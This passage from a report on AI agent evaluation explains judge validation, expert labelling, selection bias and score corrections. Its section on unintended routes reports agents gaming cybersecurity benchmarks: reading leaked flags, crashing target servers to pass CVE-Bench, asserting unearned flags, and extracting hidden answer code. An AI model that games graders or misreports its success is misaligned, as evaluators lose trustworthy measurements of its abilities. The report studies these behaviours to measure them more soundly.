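Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and c_n is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. The excess grows quickly at first and then more slowly:

| Systems or runs to choose from | c_n | Excess with 4 points of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 points |
| 26 | 1.98 | 7.9 points |
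| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 points |

The same table applies to an evaluator who runs one system ten times and publishes the best run.

The excess is smaller when the systems differ in ability, because more of the winner's lead then comes from ability. If the true scores are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of s, the expected excess becomes c_n × σ² / √(σ² + s²). With s at 8 points and the same noise, the best score among 26 systems is expected to be about 3.5 points too high. The systems tested by Peng and colleagues clearly did differ, since their scores spanned 31 points. The scores of 26 equal systems with 4 points of noise would typically span about 16.

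A narrow lead deserves little attention when the noise is large. METR (2026) warned in January that the error bars on its time horizons had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and that it therefore made little difference whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Selection can raise scores even when the evaluator acts in good faith. A careful evaluator may look for bugs after a disappointing score but accept a pleasing one without checking. Suppose scores vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the evaluator repeats only the runs that fall below 50% and keeps the second result, the average published score rises to 51.6%. Fixing real bugs is legitimate, but evaluators have to look for them after high scores as well as low ones.

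To detect a lucky winner, evaluators can run the winning system again with the same judge and settings and publish the new score. On average, the luck that helped the system win won't raise its second score. In the example with 26 equal systems, that score would be about 50%.

Repeating a run won't reveal that a judge scores too favorably. In Gao's comparison, four judges put the attack success rate for the same replies at between 3% and 53%, and each would probably give a similar figure on a second run. An evaluator who picked a judge for its result would be selecting a consistent bias, which only expert labels or other judges' verdicts can reveal. Repeating the run also won't show readers how many judges the evaluator tried. The best protection is a dated plan, written before any scores come in, that specifies the judge, the prompt, the number of runs and the rule for excluding failed ones.

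### When the agent takes an unintended route

An agent can pass a flag check without breaking in, for example by finding the solution online. Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call it cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. Their definition, like that of gaming, depends on the effect on the measurement, not on the model's intent.

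Two kinds of cheating can raise an agent's score. In "solution contamination", the agent gets information that gives away the answer. In "grader gaming", it exploits a flaw in the automated scoring. A search of CAISI's old logs found that agents solved a Cybench challenge through contamination in at least 0.3% of runs. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known vulnerabilities, agents passed in at least 4.8% of runs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the vulnerability.

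An agent can also find an answer by accident. CAISI found that the solution to one Cybench challenge had been left in a configuration file that agents could read. Opening every file in the working directory is sensible reconnaissance, but finding the flag there doesn't show whether the agent can attack the target.

CAISI's 0.3% is far below what Milner and colleagues found on Cybench, where 31.0% of the recovered flags were unsupported. The median model recovered a flag in 36% of its runs there, so roughly 11% of all runs produced an unsupported flag. But CAISI gave a lower bound for cheating that its tool had identified, while Milner and colleagues counted every flag without evidence of an earned solution. Their models were also newer, and more capable agents may find more shortcuts.

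In one of their cases, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a correct flag with little evidence for it. The agent had to run a program to reveal the flag, but it couldn't download the program and found only empty files on its own machine. It then called the challenge "well-known" and stated the flag.

Evaluators can't easily detect such cases with a simple filter. Milner and colleagues tried a detector that looked for keywords in the command that produced the flag. It raised an alarm for 28.2% of the flags that followed an executed attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it hardly distinguished them. The same command can be part of a real analysis or reveal a flag that someone left in plain view. Summary statistics about the whole run did little better. The best one ranked a random pair of runs correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

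Removing faulty challenges would solve only part of the problem. At least one model recovered the flag in 196 of the challenges. In 46.4% of these, every model that recovered the flag did so through an executed attack, and in 13.3% none did. In the other 40.3%, some models used an executed attack and others got the flag another way. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all the models.

When Milner and colleagues counted only flags supported by an executed attack, scores fell by an average of 11.4% on CTFTiny and 29.8% on another benchmark, InterCode-CTF. The drop depended much more on the benchmark than on the model, which explained almost none of the variation. Models differed widely, however, on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that measures how often models take shortcuts. Cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to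 IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Most of the unsupported flags in the study by Milner and colleagues were exposed in the environment, where any competent agent might come across them. Models may differ much more when a shortcut requires them to ignore the point of the task.

Checking where a flag first appeared and whether an exploit came before it detects both exposed flags and answers found elsewhere. But a judge still has to recognise the exploit, and on trivial or badly designed challenges even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut. The check also doesn't cover flags that an agent works out by reasoning.

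*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses code instead of a judge to detect when an agent takes them. The resulting count is reliable for the planted shortcuts but excludes loopholes that nobody knows about, and an agent that ignores the planted shortcuts may still exploit others.

Evaluators also have to protect the scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concluded that OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test seemed mainly focused on how the test's scorer worked, not on stealing the answers.

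### How to score a run that cheated

Once evaluators find a run that cheated, they have to decide what to do with it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

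| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It believed the model was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend.

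A model's success rate depends on how its cheating runs are scored. If a model solves four out of ten tasks without cheating, fails three and cheats on the other three, its success rate is 40% when cheating counts as failure and 70% when it counts as success. Discarding the cheating runs gives four out of seven, or 57%. Each method depends on a different assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed all three tasks, although it may have cheated on a task it could have solved.

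Discarding the tasks on which a model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the others. Models may well cheat most on tasks they find hard, and results on the remaining tasks would then overstate the model's ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limits.

METR's standard rule is a reasonable default because it gives a model no credit for cheating. But it works only when evaluators detect the cheating. If two models cheat equally often, the one that hides it better will get the higher score. Publishing all three results and the share of runs in which the model cheated at least lets readers see how much the score depends on the choice of rule.

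METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task can also influence how often a model cheats, and Hamin and Edelman recommend stating clear rules in the instructions. Two evaluators who test the same model with different instructions may therefore report different amounts of cheating and, under the standard rule, different scores.

METR's next update after these June figures came out in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Human scoring leaves models no automated grader to game, but it is slow and expensive.

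A more direct remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. In January, METR (2026) removed 15 tasks from its suite and changed 53, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to cheat on or the scoring contained errors. The post *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that fixing two such problems in the benchmark lowered agents' success rates. A new run shows what the model can do without the shortcut, so evaluators don't have to guess how to count the old run. But it can't reveal loopholes they haven't noticed, and the new score isn't comparable with earlier models' scores until those models have run the repaired tasks too.

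## Testing a judge against human experts

Closing a loophole makes a task fairer, but an evaluator still needs gold labels from security experts to find out how often the judge misgrades the remaining runs.

### Official guidance and researchers' proposals

In January 2026, CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released draft guidance called AI 800-2 for public comment. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary, and asks readers which are already established and which are only emerging.

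The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in July. It advises evaluators to validate judges against humans, check them for bias and calibration, tune and test them on separate data, and keep their logs as well as the tested model's. It treats using several judges as optional. The Network also notes a stricter rule in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results are sound within the test and hold outside it.

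*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) gives more detailed advice on how to build and validate a "scanner", a term it uses for any program or model that looks for a pattern in logs. Its contributors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI, METR and RAND, but the guide is a research paper and not official policy.

### Choosing what to label

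The evaluator should first write down the claim that the score has to support, such as "this agent gains administrator rights without leaving the agreed scope in at least 40% of the exercises". The claim determines which runs the experts need to label and how much error the evaluator can tolerate. With a raw score of 70%, this claim could hold even if the judge had wrongly accepted many runs, but with a score of 43%, a few wrong acceptances could bring the true rate below 40%. The Network considers it best practice to record such decisions before testing begins, which researchers call preregistration.

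The sample should consist of real runs from every agent, task type and outcome in the evaluation, and from every band of the judge's scores. *Agent-ValueBench* sampled 100 trajectories this way, and no group's share of the sample differed from its share of the full set by more than 2.6 percentage points.

Proportional sampling may produce too few of the runs that matter most. Dubois and colleagues therefore suggest labelling extra items from rare categories and extra items near the pass mark. They also advise evaluators to check runs in which the judge reported nothing, because otherwise nobody would discover what it missed.

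Extra sampling requires weights. Imagine an evaluation of 1,000 runs in which the experts label every run that the judge accepted but only some of those it rejected:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the evaluation | 100 | 900 |
| Runs that experts label | 100 | 100 |
| True successes among the labelled runs | 80 | 5 |
| Estimated true successes among all runs | 80 | 45 |

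The judge accepted 80 of the 85 successes among the labelled runs, a sensitivity of 94% before weighting. Each labelled rejection represents nine runs, so the judge probably missed about 45 successes, which lowers the estimated sensitivity to 80 out of 125, or 64%. The same weighting raises the estimated specificity from 83% to 98%.

### Labelling the items

Two security experts should label each item without consulting each other. Dubois and colleagues add that raters should get the items in random order, without seeing the judge's output or knowing what result the researcher expects. The evaluator should also remove the agents' names, since an expert may expect more from a famous model.

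The experts and the judge need the same instructions. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of how language models refine hypotheses, two raters used the judge's exact prompt. In *Agent-ValueBench*, the psychologists' scoring sheet included a rule to give the lower defensible score in ambiguous cases, but the judge's prompt did not. The most common disagreement was a 1 from the psychologists and a 2 from the judge, and the extra rule, rather than a lenient judge, may sometimes have been the cause.

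The human experts also need the same evidence as the judge. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes, for example, that a person can't decide whether an agent cheated without the full instructions it received.

One careful rater may be enough to establish a plain fact, such as whether a command ran. Other questions that sound factual may need several raters. In *ScopeBench*, for example, annotators often disagreed about whether an agent had stayed in scope.

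The rule for resolving disagreements between experts can change the judge's apparent error rates. *Tiny Moves* counts an error only if both raters report it. Suppose two security experts agree that 40 runs succeeded and 50 failed but disagree about another 10, and the judge accepts the 40 successes and the 10 disputed runs. If a success requires both experts' approval, the judge has wrongly accepted 10 of 60 failures, and its specificity is 83%. If one expert's approval is enough, its specificity is 100%.

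It is better to have the experts discuss the 10 disputed runs, still without seeing the judge's verdicts, and to ask a third expert about any they can't settle. The evaluator should also keep the original labels, because they show how hard the runs were to label.

### Keeping some labels out of sight

Evaluators usually improve a judge's prompt by studying the judge's mistakes. They then can't fairly test the improved judge against the labels that revealed those mistakes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends splitting an evaluation's data into three sets: two to five items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. It adds that the number of items in a set typically matters more than the percentage.

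The Network proposed these shares for tuning how evaluators prompt the tested model, and they are a poor fit for validating a judge. If experts label 200 runs and 60% are failures, a final set of 30% of the runs contains only 36 failures. Even a judge that got all 36 right could have a true over-credit rate of 8%. Tuning a prompt often takes a few dozen examples, so most labels should go into the final set.

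The worked example in *Seven simple steps* shows how easily the sets can mix. Dubois and colleagues built a judge to detect when models refuse to attempt capture-the-flag tasks, and it had an F1 score of 0.998 against a researcher's labels. While reviewing the results, they noticed that some models gave up and claimed the task was impossible, so they added this behaviour to the definition of a refusal and ran the judge on the validation set again. The new definition is better, but the second run isn't an independent test. Caldwell and colleagues avoided this problem in *ScopeBench* by testing the finished judge on new labels.

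### How many items are enough

A judge that makes no mistakes on a sample may still make some on other items. If its over-credit rate is p, the chance that it correctly rejects all of n independent failures is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 150 failures and no errors, the over-credit rate is therefore below about 2%. The bound rises if the judge makes mistakes:

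| True failures labelled | No errors | 1 error | 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

Only failed runs count towards the bound on over-credit, so if 40% of runs succeed, an evaluator needs about 250 labelled runs to get 150 failures. The bound on under-credit depends only on the successful runs. At the same success rate, a sample of 30 runs would contain 18 failures and 12 successes. Even if the judge graded all 30 correctly, the result would still be compatible with an over-credit rate of 15% and an under-credit rate of 22%.

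Thirty items can still expose a bad judge. A judge that wrongly accepts 20% of failures will almost certainly make at least one mistake on 30 failures, but one that wrongly accepts 5% has a 21% chance of making none. A small sample is therefore a sensible first step, since it can rule out a clearly unfit judge without a larger study.

Whether 2% is low enough depends on the score. If an agent truly succeeds in half its runs, an over-credit rate of 2% adds one point. If it succeeds in 1% of them, the same rate would triple its score. (The next section turns error rates into an interval for the corrected score.)

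The formula also assumes independent items, and verdicts on the same run often aren't. If a judge misunderstands a run, it may misgrade several requirements at once. With m items from each run and a correlation of ρ between their errors, n items carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 150 failed requirements come from 15 runs, ten from each, and the correlation within a run is 0.2, they are equivalent to about 54 independent items. If the judge makes no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate is therefore 5.4%, not the 2% that 150 independent items would give. Labelling a few requirements in many runs is usually better than labelling all the requirements in a few.

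Dubois and colleagues say it is an open question how many samples are needed to validate a scanner. In their example, they aimed to label 25% of the dataset. A percentage is a poor target because the precision of the validation depends on the number of labels. Labelling 25% of 80 runs gives 20 labels, which is too few to certify a judge. The same percentage of 8,000 runs gives 2,000, which may be more than an evaluator needs.

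### Reporting errors by agent and task

An overall error rate can hide differences between agents that change a comparison. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people evaluate language models, three human raters checked a judge's scores for work that participants had produced with GPT or Claude models. The average scores were:

| | Judge | Humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
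| GPT models | 3.85 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| Claude models | 3.56 | 3.40 | 0.16 |

The judge scored both families higher than the humans did, but the excess was about twice as large for GPT. GPT led by 0.29 points in the judge's scores but by 0.12 in the humans', so more than half of its lead under the judge came from this uneven inflation. The judge's agreement with the humans also varied by task, with a correlation of 0.58 for image generation but only 0.16 for inventing acronyms, where raters judged how funny they found the result.

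Security evaluators should likewise publish sensitivity and specificity, with the number of labelled successes and failures, for each agent and each type of task. This is expensive, since bounding over-credit at 2% for five agents separately takes 750 labelled failures. An evaluator who can't afford that could label more runs for the agents with the closest scores, where errors are most likely to change the ranking.

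A statistical model can also make better use of the labels. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose Bayesian generalised linear models, which estimate the effects of several factors on a score at once. Such a model could include one term for the agent, one for the grader and one for the combination of the two. If a judge scores every agent 5 points higher than the experts do, the grader's term captures the difference. If it scores only one agent too high, the combined term does. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents the framework as a way to test a judge while answering the evaluation's main question. Without human grades, however, the model can estimate how much two judges differ but not which is right.

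### Thirty contracts and a hundred trajectories

*SmartEval* (Goel, Capponi and colleagues, 2026) used a much weaker design than *Agent-ValueBench* did. In this benchmark, a language model writes smart contracts from descriptions and a judge scores them out of 100. Three doctoral researchers independently scored 30 of the contracts without seeing the judge's scores. Their average was 81.88, and the judge's was 81.54. The paper concludes that the judge's scores match expert judgment to within 0.34 points.

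However, 81.54 is the judge's average for all 9,000 contracts, not for the 30 that the humans scored. The judge's scores had a standard deviation of 12.87, so the average of 30 random contracts has a standard error of about 2.3 points. A judge that scored 3 or 4 points too high could have matched the humans this closely by luck. The study is therefore reasonable evidence only against very large inflation.

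Equal averages are also weak evidence that the judge graded individual contracts accurately, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the pass mark were 80, the humans' grades would pass 21 of the 30 contracts and fail 9. Even if the judge had rejected all nine, its true over-credit rate could be as high as 28%.

*SmartEval* also compares its security auditor, another language model, with Slither, a program that searches contracts for known patterns of flaws. When the auditor reported a type of flaw, Slither reported the same type 79.4% of the time. This check doesn't rely on a second language model, but it doesn't show what the auditor missed. Slither found an average of 6.4 issues per contract before the system revised the contracts, so the two would often agree by chance.

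*Agent-ValueBench* compared the human and judge scores item by item, so readers can see how often they disagreed and whether the judge's errors tended to be too high or too low. If a security rubric passes a requirement only at a score of 2, each item that a human scored 1 and the judge scored 2 would be a wrong acceptance. A full table of human against judge scores would have let readers calculate error rates for any pass mark.

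### When experts can't agree

If experts often disagree, a judge can't agree with all of them. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, had two experts grade the same answers with detailed rubrics. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.59, and their average kappa was 0.61 with GPT-4.1 and 0.60 with o4-mini. By this measure, the judges were as good as another expert, and the researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. But the comparison can't show whether either judge is better than an expert or whether its errors are systematic.

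Some disagreements between experts come from mistakes that discussion can fix. Others arise because the rubric allows more than one answer. For example, a client might put a web address in scope, and the agent attacks it after finding that it leads to a server owned by another company. One expert passes the agent because the address was on the list, and another fails it because the client had no right to authorize the attack. Adding a third expert's vote would not resolve the ambiguity in the rubric.

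*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that forced-choice ratings can mislead an evaluator who is choosing a judge. When raters must pick a single answer to an ambiguous question, they resolve the ambiguity in their own way, and a judge may resolve it differently. Judges that performed best on these ratings could be among the worst by another measure.

Evaluators can instead let experts answer "pass", "fail" or "either is defensible". Suppose experts label 35 of 100 runs as passes, 50 as fails and 15 as "either is defensible". The success rate is between 35% and 50%, and no judge, however accurate, can narrow that range. The evaluator can calculate the judge's error rates on the 85 clear runs and report the other 15 separately.

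Only a better rubric can reduce the 15. For instance, the client's rules could require the agent to confirm who owns a server before attacking it. The experts would then have to relabel the affected runs, because they labeled them under the old rubric.

Language-model judges may also agree with humans more closely on rubrics about the quality of the work than on rubrics about taste. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three humans rated the same answers to questions about culture. Agreement between judges and humans was 88% as high as agreement among the humans on answer quality, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective rubrics.

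### Tests that need no new expert labels

Expert labels are expensive, so evaluators can use cheaper tests to find problems first and to watch for changes later:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same items again | How much verdicts vary by chance | Errors that the judge repeats every time |
| Add a second judge | Items on which the judges disagree | Errors that both judges make |
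| Reorder or reformat the evidence | Whether irrelevant changes alter verdicts | Whether the original verdicts were right |
| Score altered items with known answers | Whether the judge notices those changes | The error rate on real runs |
| Rescore a frozen set after a change | Whether the new version grades differently | Whether it can grade new kinds of runs |

*Agent-ValueBench* ran its judge five times on fixed trajectories, and 94.8% of rubric items got the same score every time. In the other test, the judge differed from the humans on 8.2% of items. If the two sets were similar, the judge would make the same error every time on at least 3% of items. The International Network points out that setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation, because how the provider batches requests can also affect the output.

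Two judges that are each wrong on 10% of items would both be wrong on only 1% if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would be wrong on 5.5%, and the evaluator would get no warning because the judges would agree on those items. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures the correlation between judges' errors separately from their accuracy, using eight models from two families. This requires some labels, but an evaluator who already has a calibration set can do it with little extra work.

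Higher agreement between judges isn't evidence of higher accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) identified the parts of a rubric that five judges disagreed about most and had another model rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, this raised the judges' Krippendorff's alpha by 0.069. Agreement with experts changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so any improvement was small. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the paper's preset criteria.

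An evaluator can shuffle the findings in an audit report or change the layout of a log, then count how many of the judge's verdicts change. The events in a trajectory have to stay in order, because an exploit that comes after the flag is evidence of something different from one that comes before it.

**Altered items.** *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from RAND that generates altered test items for any judge. The software can change a response so that it deserves the opposite verdict, reword it, make it longer without improving it, or produce examples for each point on a rating scale. People review the altered items before the judge scores them. The test of EVMbench's judges lacked this review, and one of its "incorrect" reports may have been right. Altered items can also test a judge on rare events. If only two real runs left the agreed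 scope, an evaluator can create 50 more by changing addresses in the logs. But a judge that catches all 50 may still miss a real violation that looks different.

Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to validate a judge again whenever they change its model, because models respond differently to the same prompt and rubric. The simplest way to do this is to keep a fixed set of labelled runs and score it after every change to the model, prompt or summariser. If the set contains 200 runs and the old and new versions give the same verdict on all of them, the versions probably differ on less than 1.5% of similar runs. Evaluators should also rescore the set from time to time even if they have changed nothing, since a provider can alter how it serves a model. A fixed set can't reveal new weaknesses caused by new agents, so experts also have to label some recent runs.

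### When to refer a verdict to a person

Evaluators can let the judge decide clear cases and refer doubtful ones to experts. To find the doubtful cases, Dubois and colleagues suggest looking for low confidence, scores near the pass mark, and disagreement between models or between a model and a simpler method such as a keyword search.

A judge's stated confidence alone is a weak guide. A confidence cutoff can't separate verdicts when a judge gives most of them the same confidence, as one judge did in the *trajectory-judge* tests. A cutoff that suits one task may fail on another, as Afrin and Shihab found when they applied a correction fitted on other tasks.

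The results of *Agent-ValueBench* suggest that referring close cases to experts might correct some of a judge's errors. Its judge decided which of two opposing values each trajectory favoured, or called it a near-tie, and matched the humans on 92 of 100 trajectories. It called 15 trajectories near-ties, and the humans agreed on 12 of them. Sending those 15 to experts would therefore have corrected three of its eight errors and left five, including two in which the judge confidently chose the wrong value. Sending 15 trajectories chosen at random would have corrected about one error.

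Whether an expert should review a judge's verdict depends on the cost of a mistake as well as its likelihood. Caldwell and colleagues' figures imply that having an expert grade one penetration test costs about $94. If the judge has a 10% chance of being wrong, the review is worthwhile when a wrong verdict would cost more than $940. A mistake about whether an agent attacked an unauthorized system could easily cost that much, but a mistake on one of 50 minor checkpoints probably wouldn't.

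Experts also need to check both accepted and rejected runs. If they reviewed only the accepted runs in the first section's example, they would remove the 18 wrong acceptances but miss the 4 successes that the judge rejected. The score would fall from 54% to 36%, below the true 40%. Experts should therefore review a random sample of the acceptances and rejections that no rule referred to them, with each result weighted by the number of runs it represents.

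## Correcting a judged score and stating its uncertainty

Once experts have labelled enough runs to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity, an evaluator can use those two rates to estimate the share of runs that succeeded from the share the judge accepted. The number of labels limits how precise this estimate can be, and it is usually much less precise than the raw score appears.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

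Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. Let θ be the true success rate, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. In these symbols, the first section's equation for the expected raw score is:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), and solving for θ gives the correction:

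θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

The numerator is the raw score minus the over-credit rate (the score an agent would get if it never succeeded). The denominator, called Youden's J, is how much the raw score rises when the true rate goes from 0 to 1.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 500 of an agent's 1,000 runs. The agent's corrected success rate is 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33. A second agent also has a raw score of 50%, but its failures are easier to recognise, and the judge's specificity on them is 0.9. Its corrected rate is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.50, so it succeeds 1.5 times as often as the first. An evaluator who used an average specificity of 0.8 for both agents would report 0.43 for each.

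### Three sources of uncertainty

The evaluator has only estimates of p, q₀ and q₁, and the error in each carries over into θ. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

Here n is the number of runs the judge scored, m₀ is the number of labelled failures and m₁ is the number of labelled successes. With 100 labels of each kind, the three terms for the first agent are:

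| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of runs the judge scored | 0.00025 | 19% |
| The estimate of specificity | 0.00093 | 73% |
| The estimate of sensitivity | 0.00010 | 8% |

Specificity matters most here because two-thirds of the agent's runs are failures, and the judge could wrongly credit any of them. The terms add up to 0.00128. Dividing by 0.6² gives a variance of 0.00356 and a standard error of 0.06, so the simple 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.45. An interval based on the raw score alone would run from 0.47 to 0.53 and exclude the corrected rate.

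Having the judge score more runs would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would narrow the interval only to 0.23–0.44. Doubling the expert labels would narrow it to 0.24–0.42.

For small samples, Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of labels and about two of each to the scored runs, then shifting the centre slightly. In this example, the adjusted interval is 0.21 to 0.44. In their simulations, which used the same error rates and sample sizes across 21 true success rates, the adjusted interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

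The same arithmetic gives an interval for the difference between the two agents. If experts labelled 100 successes and 100 failures for each agent, the second agent leads by 17 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 30 points.

### EVMbench's 47.5%

In the grader test by Peng and colleagues, EVMbench's judge had a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.975. Correcting for those rates lowers the best Detect score slightly, from 47.5% (57 of 120 vulnerabilities) to (0.475 + 0.975 − 1) / 0.975 = 46.2%, or about 55 vulnerabilities.

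The correction would be larger if the judge made more mistakes on the reports that agents write. If the over-credit rate were 10%, perhaps because the judge accepted near misses, the corrected score would be 41.7%, or 50 vulnerabilities. The raw score could also be too low. If the over-credit rate stayed at 2.5% but the judge overlooked 10% of the correct findings because agents worded them unusually, the corrected score would be 51.4%.

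The simple 95% interval around 46.2% runs from 37% to 55%. Nearly all of its width comes from having only 120 vulnerabilities, so the interval is relevant to claims about how the agent would do on similar vulnerabilities elsewhere. For a claim about these 120 alone, the main uncertainty is the judge's error rate on real reports. The interval leaves that out because it is calculated as if the altered reports were representative of real ones.

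### Dividing the labels between successes and failures

When one error rate contributes most of the uncertainty, it makes sense to spend more of the labels on it. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a pilot of, say, ten successes and ten failures to get rough error rates, then dividing the whole budget in this ratio:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

For the first agent the ratio is 1.73, so 200 labels would cover 127 failures and 73 successes. This split would shorten the interval by about 6%. The best split, 151 to 49, would shorten it by 9%. The rule doesn't find the best split because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1.

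The rule is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody knows which runs failed until an expert has labelled them. But labelling 200 runs at random would produce about 133 failures and 67 successes for this agent, and the interval would be as short as the one the rule gives. The rule is more useful to an evaluator who can choose from an archive of runs whose outcomes are already known.

### When the judge can barely tell success from failure

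The correction divides every error by J, so it becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. When they add up to exactly 1, the judge accepts successes and failures at the same rate, so its raw score contains no information about the agent, and the formula divides by zero.

A judge can have a J near zero even when its precision is high. In Gao's comparison of jailbreak judges, the smallest model had a precision of 0.889 but a J of only 0.05, because it labelled just 16 of the 270 harmful replies as harmful, along with 2 of the 326 harmless ones. If it had labelled one more of the 596 replies as harmful, the corrected attack success rate would have risen by 3 percentage points.

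The correction can also produce an impossible rate. With an over-credit rate of 30%, a raw score of 25% gives a corrected rate of −8%. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1, which is reasonable. But if the corrected rate falls too far outside that range to be explained by chance, the evaluator should conclude that the judge's error rates on these runs differ from those in the labelled set.

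Correction can make an estimate worse. In the worked example, the judge's errors cancel at a true rate of 75%, so correcting the raw score there would remove no bias and would raise the standard error from 1.4 points to 4.8. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 result by the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner that corrected estimates can have a larger mean squared error than raw ones. But this is a weak reason to publish the raw score, because an evaluator can't know that the errors cancel without estimating them.

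### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips the two error rates and estimates the judge's average error directly. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), experts label a random sample of m runs, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average excess on that sample from its raw score on the rest:

θ = p − (1/m) × Σ (judge's verdict − expert's verdict)

Each verdict is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose experts label 150 runs and find 50 successes, while the judge accepts 75 of the same runs. The judge's success rate is then too high by 25/150, or about 0.17. If the judge also accepts half of the 1,000 unlabelled runs, the corrected estimate of their success rate is 0.50 − 0.17, or 0.33.

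A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

θ = experts' success rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled runs − judge's rate on labelled runs)

If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the experts' labels, and if λ is 1, it is the same as ordinary PPI. The evaluator chooses the λ that makes the variance smallest, which in this example is 0.46. Here is how four estimates compare with the same 150 labels, for a judge with the error rates of the worked example:

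| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels only | 0.33 | 0.26–0.41 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.33 | 0.21–0.45 |
| PPI | 0.33 | 0.25–0.41 |
| PPI++ | 0.33 | 0.27–0.40 |

An evaluator would do better to ignore this judge's scores than to correct them with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate directly how often the agent succeeds. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference (PPI) is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, provided the labelled runs are a random sample and the judge is better than chance.

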